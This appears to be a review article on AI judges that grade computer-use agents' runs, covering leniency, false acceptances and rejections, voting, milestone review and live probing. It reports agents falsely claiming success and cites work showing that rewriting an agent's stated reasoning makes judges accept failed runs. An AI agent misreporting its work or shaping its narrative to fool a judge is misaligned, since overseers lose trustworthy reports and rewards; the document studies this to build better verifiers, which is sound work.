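Browser Use, a company that sells software for web agents, measured how much a reported success rate depends on the choice of judge. As Zunic describes in *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, the company had 11 judges grade the same 104 finished runs by an agent using GPT-5.5, changing only the judge model. The success rate ranged from 62.5% with the strictest judge to 83.7% with the most lenient. The judges unanimously accepted 48 runs, unanimously rejected 9, and split on the other 47.

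The strictest and most lenient judges can't both be within 10 points of the true success rate. The company had human labels for these runs, but Zunic doesn't report how often each judge agreed with them, so the comparison doesn't show which judge was most accurate. The company also ran the comparison itself, and the article doesn't list the 11 models.

Some of the splits between judges came from vague requests. In one task, the agent had to open a recommended "space" on a website, check the profile of one of its top contributors and report the number of followers. The recommendations page required a login, so the agent used a public space instead and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges accepted this and six rejected it. More evidence wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it's unclear from the request whether a substitute is acceptable.

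Browser Use responded by asking its judge to score how much of the requested outcome the agent had delivered, from 0 to 100. In four gradings of the same runs, with one supposedly irrelevant setting changed, the pass rate varied by 20 percentage points while the average score varied by half a point. Many runs evidently scored close to the pass mark, where a small change in score reverses the verdict. A stable average can also hide changes that cancel out, such as one run gaining 30 points while another loses 30. Zunic acknowledges that consistent scores aren't necessarily correct.

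## Why judges accept plausible but wrong outcomes

Some failed runs look like successes. For example, an agent may open the right application, fill in most of the form and report that the task is complete without ever saving the change. Judges are more likely to accept these false successes than to reject successful runs. Most of the evidence comes from verdicts on whole runs, where the judge can see the final screens.

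### 27 judges on 1,019 runs

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 general models as judges of agent runs on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. It used new runs because the labels in existing benchmarks often come from unreliable scripts. Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, and other annotators checked them and approved about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks, taking up to 100 steps in some runs.

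Three people independently labelled each run after reading every screenshot, action and thought. All three agreed on 75% of the 1,128 runs. Senior reviewers settled the rest and discarded 109 runs with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours.

Every judge received the task, the agent's full record of its reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, with a red circle marking each click. The prompt included a warning that the agent might wrongly claim success in its record and that a listed action might not have taken effect. The judge had no tools and answered "success" or "fail".

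The table gives two error rates for some of the judges. False acceptance is the share of failed runs that the judge accepted, and false rejection is the share of successful runs that it rejected. The last two columns cover a hard subset of 284 runs.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | False acceptance, hard | False rejection, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
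| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 8.2% | 32.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 9.8% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | 12.1% | 13.2% | 35.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21.4% | 4.8% | 56.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 0.2% | 91.8% | 0.0% |
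| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 89.7%. On average, the 27 judges accepted 23% of the failed runs and rejected 7% of the successful ones. The three Qwen3-VL models were the most lenient, and even the version with 235 billion parameters accepted 45% of the failed runs. Nguyen and colleagues used judges from this family, which fits their finding that misjudged completion was the most common cause of failed runs.

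Leniency is common but not universal. Four of the 27 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had a higher false rejection rate than false acceptance rate. Sun and colleagues' error rates imply that GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted about 45 runs and wrongly rejected about 119, so false acceptances of every kind were only about a quarter of its errors. This contradicts their claim that accepting an incomplete task was the leading error of every judge and made up at least 48% of its mistakes. The claim may hold for the seven judges whose errors they chart.

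### The hard subset

Sun and colleagues drew the hard subset mostly from runs on which the annotators had disagreed. It contains 86 successes, some of which took convoluted routes, and 198 failures, many of which had records that looked like those of completed tasks. The judges averaged 52% accuracy, and none reached 70%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, which a judge could also score by rejecting every run, but it did distinguish successes from failures, because it judged about 70% of each correctly.

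The lenient judges were much more lenient on these runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 20% of the failures in the full set but 55% in the hard subset. The subset contains cases chosen for their difficulty, so its rates don't estimate how often a judge errs in ordinary use. They may be a better guide to how judges will do with future agents, because if stronger agents make fewer obvious mistakes, as Li's tests with coding agents suggest, more of their failures will resemble these.

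Judges were least accurate on Windows and most accurate on phones. They also caught faulty plans more often than misread screens. A judge can spot a faulty plan by reading the agent's written reasoning, but it can only detect a misread number by checking the screenshot.

### What changes a verdict

Sun and colleagues also changed one part of the input at a time and reran twelve of the judges. The table shows the average effect.

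| Change to the input | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | Within 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No red circle on clicks | No loss | 5–7% |
| No stated reasoning, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning and no actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. To measure the noise, Sun and colleagues gave some judges the same input several times at a sampling temperature of 0.7, and 6–9% of verdicts changed. Varying the screenshots therefore had no more effect than rerunning a judge on the same input. Removing all the text had a much larger effect, especially on websites, where the words an agent typed may no longer appear on the last few screens.

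Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they follow the agent's text more than the screen. Their tests only partly support this. The judge always had at least one screenshot, so the tests show that extra screenshots add little, but not whether the judge could do without any. Removing the text also made judges less accurate, so the text was useful on balance.

The effect of the stated reasoning is more mixed. A changed verdict goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the figures in the table imply that removing the reasoning made about 6.7% of verdicts wrong and corrected about 4.9%. If the agent's reasoning makes judges lenient, most of the corrected verdicts should be false acceptances that became rejections, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether they were.

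*Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that changing only the agent's stated reasoning, while keeping the actions and screenshots the same, led judges to accept many failed runs.

Too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause of these errors, at least for strong judges. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting improved its accuracy only from 89.0% to 90.4%.

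Evidence for the other causes comes mostly from reading individual errors. These cases show that an error occurs, but a judge's written explanation may not reflect what produced its verdict. Counts of error types also depend on who sorts them. *CUARewardBench* sorts 53 wrong verdicts by GLM-4.5V on whole desktop runs into five causes: 19 from faulty reasoning, 16 from misread screens, 9 from misunderstood actions, 8 from missing knowledge of the software and 1 from evidence that no screenshot could contain.

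### Trusting the agent's account

Lù and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one. The judge repeated this claim and accepted the run. In another run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge also stated in its explanation that the filter was in place.

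A judge that has only text can't notice that the agent opened the wrong product, but a judge that sees the screen can still accept a wrong outcome. In one case that Sun and colleagues show, the task required the agent to run the command "git status", which reports changes to a set of files. The command and its output never appeared in the terminal, yet several judges accepted the agent's statement that it had finished. To reject it, they had to notice that the command and output were missing, which is probably harder than noticing an error message.

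Sometimes the agent's action history is the only evidence the judge has. *WindowsWorld* (2026) reports false acceptances in which the history made an action look successful while another window covered the part of the screen that would have shown it had failed.

A judge can also mistake activity for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that call software tools instead of using a graphical interface. In one benchmark, judges treated the agents' confident closing messages as evidence of completion. In another, AppWorld, agents wrote no closing message and signalled completion through a database entry. Judges then treated longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. The best judge on AppWorld had an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Hiding the closing message from a judge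 may therefore not be enough to stop it from accepting failed runs.

### Taking a finished-looking screen for a saved change

An application can display a change that it hasn't stored. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, give three examples from runs in which a program carries out a recurring desktop task:

- The program types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file is saved.
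- It edits an image in GIMP but never exports the result to the required file.
- It adds a bookmark in Chrome, but the bookmark does not persist.

Each run looks correct on every screenshot and fails when a script inspects the stored files or settings.

In a small test, Suh and colleagues had people mark the step where failed runs first went wrong, then compared their answers with those of a judge that worked from descriptions of how each screen changed. The judge found the same step in 9 of the 10 failures that were visible on screen but in none of the 6 that were not, and closer attention to the screenshots wouldn't have helped with those six.

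In other cases the evidence is visible, but the judge mistakes a late step for the final one. Lù and colleagues report a run in which the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the cereal, added it to the cart and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. The final page was not an order confirmation, so a judge that compared it with what a completed purchase should look like could have rejected the run.

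A successful save proves only that the application stored something. In a run from Sun and colleagues, an agent repeatedly failed to insert an image correctly into a drawing in LibreCAD, a design program, then successfully saved the file. Judges accepted the run even though the saved drawing was visibly wrong.

### Missing a wrong value in the right place

A result can look right except for one value. Sun and colleagues show a spreadsheet run in which the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data were visibly not zero. In another run, an agent reached the correct Yahoo Finance statistics page for Nvidia but misread the stock's beta, a measure of how strongly it moves with the market, getting both the number and the period it covered wrong.

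*CUARewardBench* describes a smaller error, in which the agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice. The word "Once" on the alarm page is a similarly small detail. The input tests covered the number of screenshots but not their sharpness, so it is unclear how many of these errors a magnified image would prevent.

Magnification wouldn't help a judge that lacks information about what the right value is. In another task, the agent had to enlarge the text on the screen, but it magnified the entire screen instead. The judge accepted this because it lacked the information that Ubuntu has a separate setting for text size.

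Human annotators miss details too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and thought that 8 had failed. In one of them, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. A judge that caught this mistake would have been marked wrong for disagreeing with the label. This is only one expert's opinion of a small sample, but it suggests that the annotators whose labels are used to measure judges' leniency are sometimes too lenient themselves.

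### Overlooking side effects

Sun and colleagues' labelling guide gives the example of an agent that deletes an email it was only supposed to read. A judge given only the last five screenshots may miss such an action, because it can happen much earlier.

Sun and colleagues tested whether judges notice side effects, using 439 successful runs. Human annotators had found a minor action outside the task in 59 of them, such as briefly putting an item in a shopping cart, and none in the other 380. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on the two groups, so a judge that gave every run the top rating would score 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.9%. Most judges gave the top rating almost regardless of what the agent had done.

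The test covers only side effects that were negligible or that the agent reversed. Sun and colleagues considered the one successful run that caused lasting damage a safety concern and removed it from the benchmark. Lasting damage might be easier for judges to spot, but these results don't show whether it is.

### Crediting an answer the agent never checked

When a task asks a question, the agent may answer from memory or guess. Sun and colleagues count such a run as a failure even if the answer is correct, and they told the judges in the prompt to do the same. In one example, an agent presented a documentary as recently popular, although it visibly dated from 2017 and the agent had no evidence of its popularity. Several judges accepted the answer, which was fluent and named a real film.

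How often this error occurs depends partly on the rubric. A developer who cares only whether the answer is correct would accept a lucky guess, and so would count fewer false successes on the same runs. Rejecting lucky guesses makes more sense for training, because rewarding them encourages more guessing.

A judge can also credit an agent with an answer it never gave. On a map website, a user asked Lù and colleagues' agent for the travel time between two places in Pittsburgh. The agent displayed the time but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge correctly noted that the time was visible, and accepted the run.

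### When strict judges reject good work

A judge can avoid most false successes by rejecting more runs, but it then also rejects more successful ones. GPT-5.2 had the lowest false acceptance rate of the 27 judges, but it rejected 27% of the successful runs, and 70% of those in the hard subset. Sun and colleagues sort these wrong rejections into three types: the judge penalises an unexpected route to the goal, treats a detour as a failure, or refuses to accept a result because the final screen doesn't clearly confirm it. They had told the judges in the prompt that detours and retries don't matter if the final result is correct.

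The third type often occurs when evidence appears and then disappears. *WindowsWorld* reports rejections in which the agent reached the required state and then minimised the window or switched to another. In a successful run from *CUARewardBench*, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, but the screen never showed the new file's size. A cautious judge has good reason to withhold approval there, so the error comes from the limited evidence available to it.

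Other rejections are plain mistakes. One judge in *CUARewardBench* ruled that an agent had not confirmed a dialog, although the agent had clicked "OK". Another correctly identified that the agent had set a comma as the decimal separator, then reversed that conclusion later in its reasoning.

A rubric with questions about more than the outcome can make a judge stricter. Switching GLM-4.5V from ZeroGUI to SE-WSM cut its false acceptances on whole runs from 29% to 17% but raised its false rejections from 7% to 23%. *CUARewardBench* attributes the false rejections to minor imperfections that the extra questions bring up.

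Strictness can also come from how a system combines verdicts. Suh and colleagues revise a program until every test run passes. A run passes only if a judge that checks the steps approves it and, for most tasks, a second judge that inspects the machine's final state also approves. If the second judge abstains, the run fails. A program counted as reliable if it succeeded three times out of three. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, this procedure rejected 69% to 94% of the unreliable programs but accepted only 11% to 40% of the reliable ones.

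Suh and colleagues argue that these rejections add to the work of building a program without making the program less reliable. That is plausible when a rejection only leads to another revision, but less so for a live agent, which may ruin a finished task by repeating it.

Strict reference labels can make a judge look more lenient than it is. When Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's own scripts, 88% of the disagreements were runs that the judge accepted and the script rejected. In runs longer than 16 steps, agreement fell from 76% to 57% and apparent false acceptances rose from 20% to 37%. Some of those acceptances were probably correct, because scripts often reject successful runs.

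### From whole runs to single actions

A judge that scores candidate actions before execution has no final screen and usually no closing claim from the agent. A confirmation page can't mislead it, but it can still score a tap on "Save" as if the tap will store what the user asked for. It may also accept the proposer's reason for an action, as other judges accept an agent's summary. Some errors don't occur when judges assess whole runs, such as the high scores that judges gave to "wait" in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

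The findings carry over most directly when one of the candidate actions is to declare the task finished. The judge then sees the final screen and the full history, just as it would after the run. If the alarm still reads "Once", the judge may wrongly choose that action for the same reasons it would wrongly accept the finished run.

For other actions, the results in *CUARewardBench* can be compared by type of error. The table covers the SE-WSM template, which also shows the judge the later steps.

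| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Good runs rejected | Bad actions accepted | Good actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | 16.5% | 23.0% | 32.3% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 18.0% | 30.9% | 40.2% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 21.1% | 25.9% | 66.5% | 14.8% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 24.8% | 28.8% | 73.2% | 11.0% |

All four judges accepted bad actions about two to three times as often as they accepted failed runs. Three of them were too strict on runs but too lenient on actions. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary actions than for these hand-picked ones. Still, a judge's strictness on whole runs is a poor guide to its strictness on single actions.

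*CUARewardBench* suggests that a judge is easier to fool when it can't see the later steps, because a harmful action can look sensible until its consequences appear. A comparison of two templates gives this some support. GLM-4.5V accepted 55% of the bad actions with the OpenCUA-Reflector template, which ends at the judged step, and 32% with SE-WSM, which shows later steps. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also accepted fewer with SE-WSM, but the other four models tested with both templates accepted more. The templates also differ in wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the later screens.

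Evidence from OS-Critic Bench, where models judge single actions in advance, suggests that a model's leniency may be more consistent across tasks than its error rates. GPT-4o was lenient both on these actions and on the whole runs tested by Sun and colleagues, while GPT-5 was fairly balanced on both. Both models made far more errors on the single actions.

Suh and colleagues also tested a check on single actions before execution. A model receives the task, the screen, the earlier actions and the next action with a written explanation of its purpose. It blocks the action if its probability of answering "no" reaches 0.78. They created 24 actions that the model should block by running correct programs from altered starting states, for example with a dialog covering the window.

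Qwen3.6-35B-A3B let through 17 of the 24 wrong actions, while Qwen3.8-27B let through 6. But Qwen3.8-27B also wrongly blocked at least one action in 9% to 25% of correct runs, depending on the setting, compared with at most 8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With only 24 cases, the exact rates at which wrong actions got through are uncertain, but these errors resemble the false successes in whole runs. Each wrong action was a sensible step in a correct program and came with a sensible explanation, and only the screen showed that it was wrong at that moment.

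## Voting, staged review and live checks

A developer who can't train a judge can still change how a system uses it. Several judges can vote, or one judge can check a run part by part or open the app to see what happened. All three approaches can reduce false acceptances, but the evidence comes almost entirely from judging runs after they finish.

### Unanimous voting

*CUARewardBench* proposes a voting rule in which three judges assess the same case separately. The system accepts or rejects the case only if all three agree, and otherwise gives no verdict.

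The three votes come from only two models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and GLM-4.5V each provide one vote using the strict SE-WSM template, and the third comes from GLM-4.5V with a more lenient template (OpenCUA-Reflector for actions, ZeroGUI for runs). Acceptances are more reliable under a strict prompt and rejections under a lenient one, so a verdict reached under both should be more reliable than one reached under either alone.

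The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | Key desktop actions | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81.7% | 89.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| Good cases: accepted / rejected / undecided | 89 / 7 / 86 | 79 / 6 / 54 |
| Bad cases: accepted / rejected / undecided | 20 / 40 / 104 | 9 / 84 / 40 |
| Undecided in total | 190 of 346 (55%) | 94 of 272 (35%) |

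On single actions, the rule improved on the best precision and negative predictive value (NPV) of any general judge alone, which were 69.5% and 78.5%. But it gave no verdict on more than half of the actions. When the same three judges had to decide every case by majority, they were 69.7% accurate on actions and 83.1% on runs, only one or two points better than the best single judge. Voting corrected few verdicts and mainly separated the cases where the judges were reliable from those where they weren't.

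A live agent still has to do something with an undecided action. If it executes every action that the judges don't unanimously reject, it lets through 124 of the 164 bad ones. If it executes only the actions they unanimously accept, it blocks 93 of the 182 good ones.

As with a single judge, the NPV would be lower for a stronger agent. If 90% of the agent's actions were good and the error rates stayed the same, only about 41% of unanimous rejections would be right.

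### Why judges err together

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of bad actions, and their errors are independent. All three accept the same bad action with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. All three reject a bad action with probability 0.8³, about 51%, so even independent judges would leave 48% of the bad actions undecided.

Real judges see the same screenshot and tend to miss the same things. In general,

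P(all accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given A does) × P(C accepts, given A and B do)

and the last two terms are usually larger than 0.2, because a bad action that fooled one judge is more likely to fool the next. Imagine that 10% of bad actions are traps that every judge accepts, such as a tap on "Save" when "Once" is in tiny print. If each judge also accepts one in nine of the other bad actions independently, its overall false acceptance rate is still 20%. But all three now accept 10.1% of bad actions instead of 0.8%, and no number of further judges of this kind would bring the rate below 10%.

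The results in *CUARewardBench* show how large the difference can be:

| Bad cases that all three judges accept | Key actions | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Measured | 12.2% | 6.8% |

On runs, the measured false acceptance rate was nearly eight times the expected rate, although it is based on only nine false acceptances. Those nine had already passed the first two judges, and GLM-4.5V's second vote removed none of them. That vote, which used a lenient prompt, did reduce wrong rejections from 18 to 6.

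Requiring a second model to agree reduced the number of failed runs accepted more than asking the same model twice. With SE-WSM, GLM-4.5V alone accepted 22 failed runs. The number fell to 17 when GLM-4.5V had to accept a run twice, and to 9 when GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both had to accept it.

*OS-Themis* reports a similar limit when more judges have to agree. Precision rose at first and then levelled off, while recall kept falling almost linearly. One would expect this if the early votes remove the judges' individual mistakes and leave only the shared ones.

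The three-judge rule requires three calls per case. *CUARewardBench* justifies discarding the many runs without a verdict by noting that an agent in training can generate more to replace them. However, it did not test the rule in training, and it acknowledges that the discarded cases may include the most valuable examples. That seems likely, because the cases judges disagree on are often difficult.

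### Milestones and a reviewer

Voting repeats one large question. *OS-Themis* breaks the question up, using four prompts to a general model:

1. A selector reads the agent's record and picks out milestones, which are the steps that decide whether the run succeeded. It writes an observable goal for each.
2. A verifier looks at the screenshots before and after each milestone and decides whether the goal was met.
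3. A reviewer searches this evidence for gaps, such as a requirement nobody checked or a change the agent may not have saved. It can send questions back for up to two rounds.
4. A final judge reads the request, the run and the whole exchange, then gives the verdict.

Runs in its tests averaged 20 steps and seven milestones. For the alarm, the selector might omit the weekdays and list only opening the clock app, setting 6:30 and saving. The verifier would approve these milestones because they all happened, so the reviewer would have to check the weekdays.

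In a published example of how such a gap arises, a user wants "Hello, World!" at the top of a note, and the agent types "Hello, world!" with a lowercase w. The selector copies the agent's version into the milestone's goal, so the verifier checks the text against the wrong standard and praises the capitalization. The reviewer then flags the lowercase w and possible problems with the cursor position and saving the file, and the final judge rejects the run.

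The main test used 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and websites, about half of them successful. The labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts, which often mark successful runs as failures. The table also gives the accuracy of two simpler methods for comparison. DigiRL checks the screens one by one and accepts the run as soon as one appears to satisfy the goal. The version of ZeroGUI used here checks only the last two screens.

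| Judge model | DigiRL | ZeroGUI | Milestones and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.4% | 75.4% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.4% | 79.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5 | 54.5% | 76.7% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 78.1% | 86.2% |

The milestones helped every model. But neither simpler method considers all the screens together, so the table may overstate the milestones' advantage over a single careful model call that considers them all.

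Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes. These figures are for Qwen3-VL-235B.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.0% | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| No reviewer | 86.9% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| Verifier checks every step | 83.3% | 79.7% | 88.9% |
| No verifier, all milestones count as met | 81.9% | 77.2% | 90.1% |
| No final judge, every milestone must pass | 52.5% | 89.7% | 5.0% |

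Checking every step was worse than checking selected ones. *OS-Themis* attributes this to many small successes hiding the one failure that matters.

The reviewer mostly made the system stricter. It cut false acceptances from about 103 to 45 but raised false rejections from about 81 to 124 (calculated from these percentages). That tradeoff is better for training than for a live agent, which may repeat finished work after a false rejection.

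The last row shows why partial verdicts shouldn't be combined mechanically. If each of seven milestones independently passed in 65% of successful runs, only about 5% of those runs would pass all seven. An agent can fail at a step, recover and still finish the task, so the final verdict has to depend on how much each failure mattered.

Judging one run took an average of 14 calls, 165,000 prompt tokens and 118 seconds. This is tolerable during training because collecting a batch of runs takes nearly an hour and the judging happens in parallel. A developer with a limited budget could use a large model for only part of the work. Upgrading only the verifier or only the final judge from 8 to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy by about three points. Upgrading only the reviewer raised precision but left accuracy unchanged.

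The gains did not carry over well to AgentRewardBench, whose labels come from human experts. There the system with Qwen3-VL-235B reached 76.1% precision but only 54.4% recall, compared with 69.8% and 83.1% for the GPT-4o judge of Lù and colleagues. *OS-Themis* notes that many of the successful runs contain actions without stated reasoning. If that explains the low recall, the system depends heavily on the agent's own explanations of its actions. The paper also cites the shortage of successful runs as a cause, but that alone would lower precision, not recall.

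### Longer runs

Staged review should help most when a run is too long to judge in one call. *GUIDE* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 932 runs from an e-commerce platform, which people had labelled as successes or failures. The system first divides the list of actions into subtasks, without using screenshots. It then examines the screenshots for each subtask, marks the subtask as a success, partial success or failure, and records any faulty steps. A final call uses these reports to judge the run.

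The table compares its accuracy with that of WebJudge, which picks out key screenshots and judges them together in a single context.

| Steps in the run | WebJudge | Divided into subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| 10–20 | 92.5% | 94.9% |
| 20–30 | 89.0% | 93.8% |
| 30–40 | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| 40–50 | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| 50–80 | 75.0% | 93.2% |

WebJudge's accuracy fell by 18 points from the shortest runs to the longest, while the divided method's fell by only four. Only 18.2% of the longest runs succeeded, so a judge that rejected all of them would have been right 81.8% of the time, more often than WebJudge.

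The size of the fall is uncertain because the percentages for the longest runs are consistent with a group of only 44 runs, in which case the two methods differ by eight verdicts. Long runs may also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. Still, the divided method judged the same runs well, which suggests that the evidence was available but WebJudge failed to use it.

Over all 932 runs, a single call to the same model was 85.6% accurate. Dividing each run into parts and giving only a verdict on each raised accuracy to 93.2%, and adding the error reports raised it to 95.8%, so most of the gain came from dividing the runs. With the detailed prompt on undivided runs, accuracy was only 74.1%, so a prompt that works on short segments can be worse than a plain one on a whole run.

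Zhai and colleagues also tried rejecting any run with an imperfect subtask. Recall fell from 93.6% to 69.3%, a smaller drop than with the seven milestones, perhaps because each run had only three or four subtasks. With that many subtasks, a typical run takes five or six calls.

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On 480 phone runs, the method was 94.9% accurate, compared with 92.6% for WebJudge using the same model. On AgentRewardBench, its precision with the o4-mini model was 86.7%, compared with 82.0% for WebJudge. Zhai and colleagues don't report recall for that test, so the method may have gained precision by being stricter. Dividing a run also doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Most of the 39 errors on the e-commerce runs involved business rules that the request didn't state, such as what counts as a completed order.

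### Sending an agent to check

Some failures, such as an unsaved file, may leave no trace in the run, however carefully a judge divides it into stages. To catch them, the judge has to check parts of the system that the agent didn't look at.

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, use a second agent for this on Android phones:

1. A language model works out from the request what should now be true, and writes a probing task to check it.
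2. After the first agent has finished, the second agent carries out the probing task on the same phone.
3. The second agent summarises both the original run and its own findings as short claims.
4. The language model compares the claims, notes which ones confirm or contradict each other, and gives a verdict.

If the request was to take two photos, the probing task is to look for two new photos in the gallery. For the alarm, the second agent would open the saved alarm and read its repeat setting.

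Checking an app's state is usually easier than carrying out a task in it. On AndroidWorld, the second agent completed 66.7% of probing tasks in about six steps on average, compared with 53.6% of ordinary tasks in about fifteen. But one probe in three still failed, and a judge could mistake a failed search for proof that the alarm doesn't exist.

The effect is visible when the parts are added one by one. Errors are percentages of all runs by one agent on AndroidWorld.

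| Version | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run only | 88.8% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| With a simple probe | 89.5% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| With a probe planned from the expected result | 91.4% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| With claims compared | 93.1% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| With follow-up probes | 94.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

A simple probe caught most false acceptances but more than doubled the false rejections. Comparing the claims reversed much of that increase. Accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.1%, or about five more correct verdicts on 116 tasks.

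Across three agents, accuracy averaged 93.7%, compared with 88.4% for the best earlier method. The reported 19.4-point gain in average F1 overstates the improvement, because about four-fifths of it comes from an agent that succeeded on only 7.9% of its tasks. That is about nine runs, so a few verdicts can change F1 greatly. On two other phone benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.5 and 3.0 points.

The method needs capable models in both roles. When UI-TARS-72B did the probing, accuracy was 86.2%, below the 88.8% without a probe. Accuracy was also 86.2% when GPT-5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model that plans and judges. The method cost about $0.06 per task, and the extra steps on the phone took additional time.

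### What better verdicts are worth when an agent retries

Dai and colleagues also used the verdicts to decide whether an agent should attempt a task again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the judge is right with probability c, and the agent may make up to N attempts, they predict a final success rate of

P = (pc / q) × [1 − (1 − q)^N] + p(1 − q)^N, where q = pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Here q is the chance that the judge accepts an attempt. The first term covers tasks where the judge accepts an attempt, and the second covers tasks where it rejects every attempt and the agent submits the last one.

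For the V-Droid agent, p was 56.5% and c about 93.1%. The formula predicts 87% success with two attempts, but the agent reached 67.2%. That was still about four points better than with other judges. The formula treats attempts as independent, but an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so repetition helps less than predicted, as it does with voting.

### Tools for inspecting documents

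*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with and without access to a live environment. Only 104 of its 516 runs use a graphical interface, and these come from OSWorld tasks in presentations, text documents and spreadsheets. The system recreates the final state by replaying the agent's actions on a separate virtual machine, which the judge can then inspect with 15 tools.

The table gives F1 for these GUI runs, averaged over three tests.

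| Judge | Presentations (42 runs) | Text documents (24) | Spreadsheets (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 45.1% | 48.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, tools | 76.3% | 72.2% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | 58.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, tools | 83.1% | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 76.1% | 72.1% | 74.3% |

With tools, GPT-5 mini gained 18 to 31 points on GUI runs and did at least as well as the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro did without tools. It gained only 2 to 7 points on web searches, files and databases. Shi and colleagues report an overall gain of 13 points, which therefore understates this model's gain on GUI runs. DeepSeek's gains were more even, at 9 to 25 points on GUI runs and 6 to 19 elsewhere.

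The benchmark's description suggests that the judges without tools worked only from the recorded actions. If so, part of the gain came simply from seeing the finished document, and a final screenshot might have provided some of that gain without tools. The groups are also small, so differences of a few points mean little.

More turns of interaction helped, especially the first few, but more information did not always help. On text documents, GPT-5 mini scored 76.9% when its tools returned only screenshots and 54.5% when they also returned a text outline of the screen. Raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to high lowered its score in all three groups.

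Replaying the run on a copy is safer than sending an agent to the user's phone. An agent that opens the alarm list to check the repeat setting could accidentally switch the alarm off, which would be harmless on a copy. But a replay works only if the software responds the same way twice, and Shi and colleagues excluded tasks where it didn't.

### Before an action or only afterwards

Judges can vote on a candidate action before it is executed, using the request and the current screen, but how much this would help is unknown. In *CUARewardBench*, every judge that voted on an action had seen at least the screen that followed it. *LiteGUI* votes before execution, but all its votes come from a single verifier.

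The milestone and subtask methods need a record of what happened, so they can't assess a tap that hasn't occurred. The live checks also look for the results of actions. A judge could inspect the app before an action, for example to see if a weekday alarm already exists, but leaving a half-filled form might discard what was entered. Reading a file's attributes directly avoids that problem.

The exception is a candidate action that declares the task finished. The result exists by then, so a system could run a staged review or a live check before letting the agent stop. Two minutes of checking is easier to justify once per task than before every tap. *OS-Themis* and Dai and colleagues tested a similar approach, but their agents restarted the task after a rejection. On a user's own phone, the agent would have to continue from where it was and repair the mistake, which might no longer be possible.

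## Trained judges and their effect on agents

A developer with enough labelled steps can train a judge instead of prompting a general model. The trained judge is usually smaller and faster. Training requires both right and wrong actions, but demonstrations contain mostly right ones. The source of the wrong actions largely determines which mistakes the judge learns to catch.

### Where the wrong actions come from

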